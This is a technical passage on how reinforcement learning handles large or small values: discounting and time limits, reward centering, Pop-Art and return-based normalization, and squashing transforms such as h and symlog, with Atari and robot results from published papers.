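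Training with γ = 1 matches the Atari score, which is undiscounted, but the agents that Hessel and colleagues trained this way did very poorly overall. One exception was Bowling, where the undiscounted agent, which also learned from unclipped rewards, beat two well-known successors of DQN. The researchers also let agents adjust γ during training. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), rose to around 1,000 steps in games such as Robotank and Bank Heist but shrank in Surround and Double Dunk, so a fixed γ is a compromise between games.

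A time limit also keeps the return finite, even when γ = 1. Many simulators have one, often 1,000 steps in standard robot tasks. Restarting regularly gives the agent more varied experience, but the learning target is wrong if the code treats running out of time as a true ending. When a robot falls over and the episode ends, no further reward is possible, so the correct target is the final reward r. When a walking robot runs out of time, it could have continued to earn rewards, so the correct target is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the critic's value for the next state.

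Take the endless row of states where each step pays 1, and suppose that all of the states look the same to the critic. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If the code stops each episode after 200 steps and treats this as an ending, one target in 200 is 1 and the others are 1 + 0.99V. The estimate then settles where

V = 1 + 0.99 × (199/200) × V

which is about 67. A limit of 1,000 steps gives 91. At γ = 0.999, the same limit of 1,000 gives 500, half of the true value.

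*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) proposes different remedies depending on whether the task really ends at the time limit. If the task would continue, the code should keep bootstrapping when time runs out (partial-episode bootstrapping). If the task does end, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Otherwise, the critic has to give a state the same value whether 900 steps remain or one.

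"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" demonstrates two ways to handle time limits in a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1 and each episode lasts at most three steps. Ordinary Q-learning always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. An agent that receives the remaining time as input stays still if both goals are out of reach. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent always goes for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy without a time limit.

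The same remedies help deep agents. Pardo and colleagues tested PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used actor-critic method, on simulated robots. Training at γ = 1 often diverged when the agent did not receive the remaining time as an input. When it did, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end of the episode to gain extra distance. This works if the task ends there, but not if the robot is supposed to keep going. With partial-episode bootstrapping, Hopper trained on episodes of a few hundred steps and could then hop for at least a million steps.

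Timeouts also interfere with experience replay. How often an agent runs out of time depends on its policy, so old timeouts in the buffer become misleading as the policy changes. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning's performance deteriorated quickly as the buffer grew. When the agent bootstrapped at timeouts, the buffer size had almost no effect.

The disadvantage of bootstrapping at timeouts is that the critic has to be reliable there. The target at a true ending contains no estimate, so it ties the critic to rewards the agent received, but in a task that never ends, every target contains an estimate. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the agent explores enough to make good predictions.

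### Subtracting the average reward

In the endless row of states, the critic has to learn a value of 100 for every state, although a number that is the same everywhere is useless for choosing actions. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, show that most continuing tasks, which have no episodes, have a similar problem. If a policy earns an average reward of r̄ per step, then

value of a state = r̄ / (1 − γ) + centered value of the state

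A state's discounted value is the sum of two terms. The first is r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the average reward, and the second is the centered value, the expected discounted sum of each reward minus r̄. The first term grows as γ approaches 1, but it is the same for every state, so only the centered value helps the agent choose between actions.

In their example, an agent moves around a loop of three states, A, B and C. It receives a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other two moves, so the average reward per step, r̄, is 1.

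| γ | Values of A, B and C | Centered values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15, 3.93, 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07, 8.97, 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01, 98.99, 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

At γ = 0.99, a 2% error in the value of A is enough to hide the whole difference between A and B.

Reward centering removes the constant term by using r − r̄ in place of r in the TD error. The agent doesn't know r̄, but it can estimate it with a running average of its rewards. In off-policy learning, the running average estimates the average reward of the policy that gathered the data, which may be wrong for the policy the critic is evaluating. An error of k in r̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). In one experiment, the true average was 0.25 but the running average settled near 0.5, which at γ = 0.99 shifts every value by about 25.

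Naik and colleagues therefore prefer to adjust r̄ with the TD error:

r̄ ← r̄ + β η δ

where β is a positive constant. If rewards keep turning out better than predicted, δ is positive on average and r̄ rises. This usually leaves part of the offset in place. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give a formula for tabular learning, according to which the method removes a fraction βn/(1 − γ + βn) of the average value over n states. For the three-state loop with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 97%.

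Naik and colleagues tested reward centering on a queuing task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 when only a limited number of servers are free. At γ = 0.99, the learned values were about 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, they were 1,434 and 0.51. Centering removes an offset equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so the values at γ = 0.99 imply an average reward of about 2.7. The offset at γ = 0.999 should therefore have been close to 2,700, and ordinary Q-learning had probably learned only about half of it by the end of training. Its performance also fell as γ approached 1, while the centered version did well even at γ = 1. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all rewards changed how quickly ordinary Q-learning learned but made little difference to the centered version.

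The results on larger tasks are less dramatic. Wan and colleagues tested four actor-critic methods on 15 simulated robot tasks and measured changes in performance relative to a random policy. Adding 100 to every reward severely reduced performance in almost all cases. On a four-legged robot called Ant, two of the methods ended up worse than random. Centering eliminated this problem. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced performance on a humanoid robot by 42% to 75%, depending on the method. Centering greatly reduced the harm from a large γ but did not always remove it, so γ still needed tuning.

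With the original rewards, centering improved soft actor-critic by an average of 158%, mostly because one swimming task improved by 2,273%. The other gains were modest, but useful for such a simple change. Soft actor-critic improved by about 7% on average over the other 14 tasks, PPO by 8.5% on average, and DQN by 11% on six Atari games.

Centering is unsuitable for ordinary episodic tasks. If an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should reach the goal quickly. Subtracting the average reward of −1 changes every reward to 0, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal.

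Some algorithms drop discounting and maximize the average reward per step, which never exceeds r_max. Wan and colleagues list several deep versions from 2021 to 2024 that improved on their discounted counterparts in continuing robot tasks, including a form of soft actor-critic by Hisaki and Ono. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) cites another average-reward soft actor-critic by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025). It is unclear whether these algorithms also struggle with large reward offsets, since Wan and colleagues tested only discounted algorithms. Averaging can't help if rewards grow by 2% per step, because the average then also grows without limit.

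### Games that a good player never loses

Some Atari games seem to allow unlimited return. Toromanoff and colleagues report that in easy games such as Atlantis, trained agents never die, so their scores are roughly proportional to the time allowed. An agent given 30 minutes scores about six times as much as one given 5 minutes. Published studies had used both limits, so their scores were not comparable. Even under the same limit, several strong agents had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because they all ran out of time.

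The researchers recommended letting games run indefinitely, with a practical limit of 100 hours, and stopping early only after 5 minutes without a reward. The early stop was needed because an emulator bug could leave Battle Zone running for more than 20 hours with no reward and no ending. Under these rules, their best agent was still gaining points after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. They recorded these scores as infinite, but counted them as twice the human world record when calculating averages.

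A hundred hours is 21.6 million frames, or 5.4 million decisions if the agent acts on every fourth frame. This doesn't prove that the games could last forever, but even if they could, only the undiscounted score would be unbounded. The discounted return would be finite even without reward clipping, because the console stores the score in limited memory, which bounds how much it can change in one step. The rewards neither grow exponentially nor have the heavy tails of the St. Petersburg gamble.

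The score counter can also cap the total. When an agent reaches 1 million points in Asterix, the counter returns to zero and the emulator sends a reward of −1 million. Toromanoff and colleagues saw scores rise to a million and then fall to random values, even though the agent was playing almost perfectly. Video Pinball and Defender had the same bug. Seven of the human world records they list are 999,999 or 1,000,000, which suggests that counters limit people's scores too.

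The bug has little effect on an agent with clipped rewards, which receives −1 instead of −1 million. Without clipping, a critic would learn to assign a very low value to reaching a million points. The researchers recommend ignoring these rewards, which are easy to recognize because no genuine reward in the 61 games is below −1,000.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) found a more surprising source of points in Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which has no critic. The strategy makes 798 random variations of a network's weights, plays one game with each, and moves the weights towards the 50 highest-scoring variations. Only the ranking of the scores affects the update, so a score of a million causes no numerical problems.

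One of their agents completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, but the platforms started to blink and the agent gained close to a million points before the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps. The exploit was unreliable, since the same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. The researchers didn't know what caused the bug, and because the episode was cut off, it is unclear whether the agent would have kept gaining points. Its score was well below the human record of 2.4 million that Toromanoff and colleagues list for the game.

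Another Q\*bert agent found a loop that could plausibly go on for much longer. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat this.

If a DQN agent learned either trick, clipping and discounting would keep its values small but would not make the behavior more desirable. Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents on clipped rewards in Bank Heist, and the agents found a bonus that reappeared whenever they changed level. They kept collecting it until time ran out.

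## Adaptive normalization of value targets

Reward clipping keeps a critic's targets small but changes the agent's objective. Adaptive normalization leaves the rewards unchanged and trains the critic on rescaled targets. The agent converts the critic's predictions back to the original scale when it needs them. The appropriate scaling changes as the agent improves, so the algorithm has to keep adjusting it during training.

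In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It addresses the imbalance described earlier, in which doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers.

### How Pop-Art works

The lower layers of the critic turn a state x into features h(x), and a final linear layer turns the features into a normalized prediction n(x) = w·h(x) + b. The value in the original units is

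V(x) = σ n(x) + μ

where μ is a running mean of the targets and σ is their running standard deviation. When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm first updates these statistics:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

Here ν is the running mean of the squared targets, and β sets how quickly old targets lose their influence. The algorithm then adjusts the last layer to cancel the effect of the new units:

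w ← (σ_old / σ_new) w

b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new

Finally, it takes an ordinary gradient step that moves n(x) towards the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ.

Suppose that μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 0.01, and a target of 1,000 arrives. The mean rises to 10 and σ to about 99.5, so the network trains on a normalized target of 9.95 instead of 1,000. Another state had a predicted value of 2. After the adjustment, its normalized prediction is −0.0804, so its predicted value is still 99.5 × (−0.0804) + 10 ≈ 2. Without the adjustment, the unrelated target would have raised it to 209.

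Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that, with plain gradient descent and a squared error, Pop-Art makes exactly the same predictions as ordinary training in the original units with the updates to the lower layers divided by σ². The running mean μ does not appear in these equivalent updates. Adam and RMSProp instead rescale the step for every weight, including those in the last layer. Practitioners can combine them with Pop-Art, but the exact equivalence then no longer holds.

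### A limit on every normalized target

The statistics change before the network does, so a huge target increases σ before the network learns from it. Let d be the distance between the new target and the old mean. The mean moves by βd towards the target, which leaves a distance of (1 − β)d. The new variance is at least β(1 − β)d², because the new target contributes that much even if all earlier targets were identical. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

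|Y − μ| / σ ≤ √((1 − β)/β)

At β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100. The proof requires no assumptions about the targets, so the limit would hold even for payoffs from the St. Petersburg gamble. But it applies only to the target, and the error also depends on the network's normalized prediction, which has no such limit.

A larger β limits the normalized targets more tightly. At β = 0.5, they all lie between −1 and 1, but the statistics then depend mostly on the last few targets. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that this badly distorts the distribution of the normalized targets. They suggest keeping β small and aiming for a standard deviation below 1 instead. They also suggest starting with a very large ν, such as 10⁴ or 10⁶, so that the first targets mainly set the scale and the network learns little from them.

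### Tests on rare targets and Atari games

In the first experiment, a small network had to read a binary number and output its value. The numbers were between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. The researchers compared plain gradient descent, Pop-Art, and a version that normalized the targets without adjusting the last layer, and tuned the step sizes for each.

Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to handle the rare target of 65,535, so its predictions for ordinary numbers hardly improved. Normalization allowed a learning rate ten times as high, but without the adjustment, the error on ordinary numbers was high after each appearance of 65,535 because the change in normalization had altered all the other predictions. Normalization without the adjustment worked best when its statistics updated slowly, at β = 0.0001. Pop-Art performed much better than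 either method and could use a β of about 0.32, which keeps every normalized target within about 1.5 of zero. RMSProp did about as well as plain gradient descent.

The researchers then trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games and recorded the typical size of the gradient in each game. Without clipping, the sizes for the middle 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude, too wide a range for any one learning rate. Clipping rewards and errors reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude. Pop-Art with unclipped rewards reduced it to less than two, from roughly 1 to 20.

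Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipped Double DQN on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percentage points on a scale where 100% is human performance, but individual games changed a lot:

| Game | Random play | Clipped Double DQN | Double DQN with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 23 | 68 | 102 |
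| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, while the clipped agent had no reason to prefer a ghost to a pellet. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to quickly shoot a mothership, which earns many points and leads to the next level, but the clipped agent scored more in the long run by shooting at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds.

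Short-sightedness is a less convincing explanation for Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command, where the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play. The agent seems to have failed to learn these games at all, so a well-scaled gradient was not enough.

Pop-Art also did poorly in *Observe and Look Further* (2018), which introduced Ape-X DQfD, an Atari agent that learns partly from human demonstrations. The agent performed significantly worse when the researchers replaced its nonlinear transform of values (covered in the next section) with Pop-Art. They suspect that the training batches contained highly rewarding states from the start, and that the network made destructive updates before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. This is plausible even though normalized targets are limited, since at β = 0.0001 the limit still allows an early target to be 100 standard deviations from the mean.

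### One agent for many games

Differences in scale matter more when one network learns several tasks. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games at once using IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many machines in parallel. Both the actor's and the critic's updates grow with the size of the returns, so games with large returns dominate the updates to the shared weights. Clipping rewards only partly solves this, because a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step still has much larger returns than one that gives it once a minute.

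PopArt-IMPALA keeps a separate μ and σ for each game, and its critic has one output per game. It also normalizes the actor's update, by replacing the usual difference between return and predicted value with

(G − μ_i)/σ_i − n_i(x)

where i is the game. Only the critic knows which game it is. The actor has to work this out from the screen, so the trained agent can play without a label.

| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
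|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | about 0% |
| PopArt-IMPALA | 110% | 101% |

These are median scores as a percentage of human performance. The unclipped result was 107% when test games started with random opening moves and 94% when they started from positions that human players had reached. A version with one output per game but no normalization did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the gain did not come from the extra outputs. The method also raised the average score on 30 three-dimensional tasks from 61% to 74%.

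The learned mean μ differed widely between games. With unclipped rewards, it rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never exceeded 15 in Bowling. In Q\*bert, μ rose and fell with the agent's returns as performance became unstable.

*SHRED* (2026), which trains simulated road users by letting them interact with each other, still uses this design, with one PopArt layer for each type of road user. However, separate statistics require task labels. *AMAGO-2* (2024) uses one PopArt layer for all tasks, which makes the overall size of the losses predictable but does not remove the differences between tasks. *ARROW* (2026), which trains one agent on a sequence of tasks without labels, instead multiplies each game's rewards by a constant chosen in advance, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. This is simple, but finding the constants requires training an agent on each game first.

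PopArt can also help with a single task. In *AMAGO* (2023), the actor and critic share one network and one loss, and normalization keeps either term from dominating the loss, so extreme gradient clipping isn't needed.

### Scaling the errors by past returns

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, leave the targets alone and divide each TD error by a scale σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²]

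R is the reward, G is the return the agent collected, and γ is the discount factor, which is set to 0 on the last step of an episode. On most steps, the predictions for the current and next states nearly cancel, so early in training the TD error is about as large as a reward. The last step has no next state to cancel the prediction, so the error can be as large as a whole return. This happens once every T steps in episodes of T steps, so Var(γ) is approximately 1/T when the discount factor is close to 1 on the other steps.

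Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, episodes last 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. The rewards never vary, so dividing them by their standard deviation would mean dividing by zero. The second term of the formula still gives a σ of about 4.1.

Pop-Art gives old targets less weight over time, whereas return-based scaling uses all the data the agent has seen. Return-based scaling has no hyperparameters to tune and doesn't change the network's weights between gradient steps. To account for an unusually large new reward before the network learns from it, the method also calculates the scaling factor σ for the current batch and uses the larger of that value and the σ calculated from all the data.

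They tested the method on 57 Atari games with R2D2, a successor of DQN with a memory. With a single value output, the method made no meaningful difference to the scores. They attribute this mainly to Adam, which already evens out the updates when losses are large, though not when they are small. With plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the agent played about as badly as a random one at every learning rate they tried.

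The results changed when the network had ten value outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 1 with clipped or unclipped rewards. Scaling greatly improved the agent because it kept any one output from dominating the shared layers, whereas without scaling the ten outputs performed about as well as one. Pop-Art did almost as well overall but had a much lower median score. These runs used only one random seed per game.

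Pop-Art was also unstable in Asterix, where the score counter resets and produces a reward of −1 million. Pop-Art's scale jumped and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while return-based scaling stayed stable. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to Pop-Art's fast-moving statistics. Their settings of β = 0.001 and a cap of 1,000 on σ may have contributed. The cap meant that a target of −1 million could be normalized to nearly −1,000, whereas without it no normalized target could exceed about 32 in magnitude.

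A related problem occurs when an algorithm divides errors by their own recent size. As the predictions improve, the errors shrink, and the algorithm magnifies the remaining noise. In a simple regression task with a correct answer of zero, this caused the error to jump by a factor of 1,000, recover and jump again, indefinitely. Return-based scaling avoids this because it uses rewards and returns, which don't shrink as the critic becomes more accurate.

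In Skiing, every step has a large negative reward, so a critic whose predictions start near zero can take 500 million frames to get the average value right. Initializing the bias of the critic's last layer to the average return removed this delay, and the agent passed human performance after 2 billion frames. Pop-Art doesn't provide this shortcut, because it adjusts the last layer to keep its predictions unchanged when μ changes.

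### Running averages and a Kalman filter

Running normalization, a simpler and very common method, subtracts a running mean from each reward or return and divides by a running standard deviation. It does not adjust the last layer, so if a critic learns from the normalized values, every change in the statistics makes its old predictions slightly wrong, as in the regression experiment. A plain average over all past returns also adapts slowly when the agent improves.

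Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, replace the running statistics with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter stores an estimate x of the average return and a number P for the uncertainty of that estimate. For each new return G, it calculates

P ← P + Q

K = P / (P + R)

x ← x + K(G − x)

P ← (1 − K)P

where Q is the expected drift of the average and R is the variance of the noise. The normalized return is (G − x)/√P, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the filter is uncertain, K is large and x adapts quickly.

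With PPO, the filter cut the number of episodes needed to reach a target score from 306 to 77 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and from 991 to 750 on LunarLander, a simulated landing. Both tasks are small, and the researchers tuned Q and R for each model and task. On CartPole with R = 1, raising Q from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of episodes needed from 69 to 170.

The filter doesn't solve the problem of large values. P measures uncertainty about the average return, not the spread of the returns. With fixed Q and R, P doesn't depend on the returns, so rewards 1,000 times as large produce normalized returns 1,000 times as large. Xia and Li also tested an adaptive version that estimates R from recent errors. For small Q, P settles near √(QR), so the same increase in rewards would still make the normalized returns about 32 times as large.

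### Very large and very small rewards

Normalization should help with tiny rewards as well as huge ones. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested this on Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling object. It multiplied all rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000 and compared A2C, a basic actor-critic method, with and without PopArt. Scores were scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, then averaged over the middle half of the results from 12 seeds.

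| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt completely rescued the agent at the largest scale, at a small cost at the normal scale, but it did nothing for the smallest.

The actor's loss may explain the difference. It includes a bonus for random actions, with a weight of 0.01 that doesn't depend on the rewards. If PopArt normalized only the critic, the actor's learning signal at a scale of 0.001 would be a thousand times weaker than usual, and the bonus would dominate it. At a scale of 1,000, the bonus would be negligible and gradient clipping would limit the step. Luo did not test this explanation. If it is correct, normalizing the actor's update too, as PopArt-IMPALA does, should help with small rewards.

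Disco103, an update rule found by automated search, could learn from small rewards, scoring above 0.8 at all seven reward scales tested between 0.001 and 1,000. It has a memory that persists between updates, and when Luo reset this memory after every update, the scores fell below 0.2 at every scale under 1.

### Why normalization does not stop a feedback loop

Bootstrapped targets include the critic's own predictions, converted back to the original units. If this feedback makes the predictions and targets grow together, Pop-Art adjusts its normalization to the new scale but does not remove the feedback.

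In the faulty critic from the first section, each target was 1 plus 1.0098 times the current estimate. If each update moves the estimate all the way to its target and β = 0.01, μ eventually settles at about 51% of the latest target and σ at about 29%. The normalized target is then about 1.7 and the normalized error about 0.03, whether the estimate is a thousand or a billion. The loss therefore shows no sign of divergence, and anyone checking for it has to convert the predictions back to the original units first.

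The equivalence that van Hasselt and colleagues proved implies that, under plain gradient descent, Pop-Art has no effect on the predictions of a critic with fixed features and one linear layer. Such a critic has no lower layers whose updates Pop-Art could scale, so Pop-Art cannot stop it from diverging. In a deep network, smaller updates to the lower layers might weaken a feedback loop that runs through the features, but this is not guaranteed.

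The experimental evidence is indirect. In the study of the deadly triad, van Hasselt and colleagues saw Atari value estimates exceed a million even though no reward was larger than 1, so large rewards are not necessary for runaway growth. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) analyzes critics trained with Adam, which also normalizes the size of updates. Even with Adam, whether a critic diverges depends on whether raising its estimates raises their targets even more. When it does, the weights grow steadily and the Q-values of a network with L layers grow roughly as the number of updates to the power L.

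*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) normalized the features that enter the last layer instead of the targets. This completely prevented Q-values from diverging when the agent trained heavily on a small amount of early data. Most of the growth in Q-values took place in the last layer, where Pop-Art leaves the updates at their original scale.

Pop-Art could even slow recovery from a temporary spike. If estimates stay near a million long enough for σ to reach the same size, and then fall back below 100, σ needs about 184,000 updates at β = 0.0001 to fall to 100. Until then, the lower layers receive extremely small updates under plain gradient descent. Return-based scaling avoids this problem because its σ depends on collected rewards and returns, not the critic's predictions. It can't stop the divergence either, but the scaled errors grow with the estimates, so the divergence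 is visible in the loss.

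## Squashing large values with a nonlinear transform

Pop-Art has to keep estimating the scale of the targets, and its estimate can lag behind or jump. A fixed function that shrinks large values more than small ones avoids this problem. The critic learns the shrunken values, and the agent expands them when it needs the originals.

### The transformed Bellman operator

*Observe and Look Further* introduced the best-known version, which uses the function

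h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The transform h turns 1 into 0.42, 100 into 10.05 and 10,000 into 199. Above 10,000, the linear term is larger than the square-root term, and h approaches division by 100 as values grow.

The network's output Q̃ is a prediction of h(Q). To build a target, the algorithm undoes h on the best prediction for the next state, discounts the result, adds the reward and applies h again:

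target = h( r + γ h⁻¹(max Q̃(s′, a′)) )

Suppose the next state is worth 100, the reward is 0 and γ is 0.99. The network predicts 10.05 for the next state. Undoing h gives 100, discounting gives 99, and applying h again gives a target of 9.99.

In a deterministic problem, the transform h doesn't change the best policy. Each action has one reward and one next state, so there is no averaging to stop the h applied in one sweep from canceling with the inverse applied at the start of the next. Many transformed sweeps therefore give the same result as undoing h once, doing the same number of ordinary sweeps, and applying h once at the end. The estimates converge to h(Q\*), where Q\* is the optimal Q-function. Because h is increasing, the action with the highest squashed value also has the highest true value.

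When chance plays a part, the algorithm averages targets that it has already squashed, and the cancellation fails. The paper proves that the update is still a contraction if

γ < 1 / (L_h × L_h⁻¹)

where L_h and L_h⁻¹ are upper limits on the slopes of h and its inverse. These are 0.51 and 100, so γ has to be below about 0.02. The agent in the paper used 0.999.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very conservative. It combines the slope of h near zero with the slope of the inverse at very large values, and these occur together only when a large reward cancels a large future value of opposite sign. For example, if an action with reward −99 leads to a state worth 100, a small error in that state's squashed value becomes about eight times as large in the target. If no reward or initial estimate is negative, this cannot happen, and each sweep multiplies the largest squashed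 error by at most √γ, so the update is a contraction for any γ below 1. A contraction guarantees that the estimates converge, but in a stochastic problem the limit may not be h(Q\*).

### Undervalued gambles

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 40, another gives either 100 or nothing with equal probability, and the episode then ends. The certain reward has a squashed value of 5.80. The gamble's is 5.02, the average of 10.05 and 0. A critic trained with a squared error learns these averages, so the agent takes the certain 40 although the gamble is worth 50 on average. More data won't correct this mistake. Undoing h turns 5.02 into about 32, and the agent would choose any certain reward above that over the gamble. With losses the bias is reversed, so the agent prefers an even chance of losing 100 to a certain loss of 40.

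Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm reduced the value of the St. Petersburg gamble in the same way. The square-root part of h alone would make that gamble worth about as much as a guaranteed payment of 6, but the linear part still has an infinite average, so h as a whole does not make the gamble's value finite. Bernoulli was describing what people want, whereas an agent trained with h avoids risk as a side effect of a numerical fix, and researchers still judge it by its average score.

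The Atari emulator is deterministic unless researchers add randomness, so the bias probably does less harm there than in a task like trading.

### Atari results and the temporal consistency loss

Ape-X DQfD, the agent in *Observe and Look Further*, learned from unclipped rewards on 42 Atari games. With a slightly enlarged network, it did better than the average human on 40 of them, while the earlier agents in the comparison did so on at most 32. It is hard to say how much of this improvement is due to h, because a quarter of every training batch came from an expert player's demonstrations, which the strongest earlier agents did not have. The agent also used a longer horizon (γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99) and a temporal consistency loss to keep training stable at that horizon.

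With γ at 0.999, consecutive states have almost the same value, and they look almost the same on the screen. When the network raises its estimate for the first state, it tends to raise its estimate for the second as well, which raises the next target for the first. The temporal consistency loss discourages this by penalizing the difference between the network's current prediction and the target network's prediction, both for the next state and its best action.

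The researchers removed one component at a time on six games. Without h, the agent remained stable but scored much lower. Without the temporal consistency loss, the agent learned faster at first, but then its performance collapsed, and the program often crashed with floating-point errors. In these tests, h improved learning, but the consistency loss, rather than h, prevented divergence.

Squashing can even slightly strengthen a feedback loop. At a value of 100, a squashed prediction that is 0.1% too high corresponds to a value about 0.17% too high, which more than offsets the 0.1% reduction from a discount factor of 0.999.

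Several later agents adopted h. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first deep RL agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. The agent trains 32 policies with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999, and has separate networks for the game's score and for a novelty bonus. Combining two squashed predictions exactly requires undoing h on both, adding the results and applying h again, but Badia and colleagues found that adding the squashed predictions directly worked about as well. MuZero, which plans by searching through a learned model of the game, uses the same square-root transform.

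Agent57 still had trouble with long horizons. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, point out that its learning was generally very unstable with a discount factor of 0.9999. The agent relies on a separate controller to choose a lower discount factor in games where this happens.

### DreamerV3 and symlog

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its actor and critic on imagined sequences. They wanted one set of hyperparameters to work for every task, so the critic had to cope with returns of any size. They used a logarithm that also accepts negative numbers:

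symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

Its inverse is symexp(x) = sign(x)(e^|x| − 1).

| Value | h | symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 4.62 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,999 | 13.82 |

Symlog leaves very small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones far more than h does. A network can therefore move its prediction from 0 to a million with a modest change in its output.

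Symlog's weakness is that small errors in the output become percentage errors in the value. If the output is 0.1 too high, a large value is about 10% too high, whether it is a thousand or a million. If a step has no reward, the discounted target is also about 10% too high, so discounting barely reduces the error in symlog units. The contraction proof for h doesn't cover symlog, because the slope of symexp has no upper limit.

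The first version of DreamerV3 undervalued gambles more severely. Its critic averaged returns in symlog units and then applied symexp to the average. For an even chance of 100 or nothing, the average is 2.31, which symexp turns into about 9, so the agent would have preferred a guaranteed 10 to a gamble with an expected value of 50.

### Averaging before squashing

The undervaluation disappears if the algorithm averages over random outcomes in the original units. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) approximate this with two learning rates. The algorithm converts its current estimate back to the original units and uses the first rate to move it a small fraction of the way towards the target. It then takes the logarithm of the result and uses the second rate to move the squashed estimate towards that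 value.

With an estimate of 50 and a first learning rate of 0.01, payoffs of 100 and 0 give modified targets of 50.5 and 49.5. A logarithm is almost straight between two numbers this close, so averaging after squashing introduces little error. With symlog, the estimate for the gamble would settle at about 49.8 instead of 9, but learning would be slower. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that their method converges to the correct squashed values even when outcomes are random.

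The logarithmic mapping was designed to make small values easier to learn, not to control large ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.005 from 50 steps away and 0.00003 from 100 steps away. A network that shares weights between these states has trouble learning the tiny differences between actions in the more distant one. On a logarithmic scale, each extra step of delay subtracts roughly the same amount, so the differences between actions are closer in size across the two states. Dann and Thangarajah report that the method matched DQN on Atari at γ = 0.96 but became much worse at 0.99, even with clipped rewards.

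*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler solution, now used in DreamerV3. The critic assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values whose spacing grows exponentially (the next section explains how). The agent averages these values in their original units, weighted by probability, so if the critic gives 100 and 0 equal probability, the estimate is correctly 50.

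### How much symlog contributes

In the first version's tests, symlog did better than dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, and slightly better than the square-root transform. In the 2025 paper, Hafner and colleagues removed components one at a time on 14 tasks. Regularizing the world model mattered most, followed by normalizing the actor's returns, then predicting rewards and values as probabilities over exponentially spaced values. They note that each component is critical for some tasks but may not affect others.

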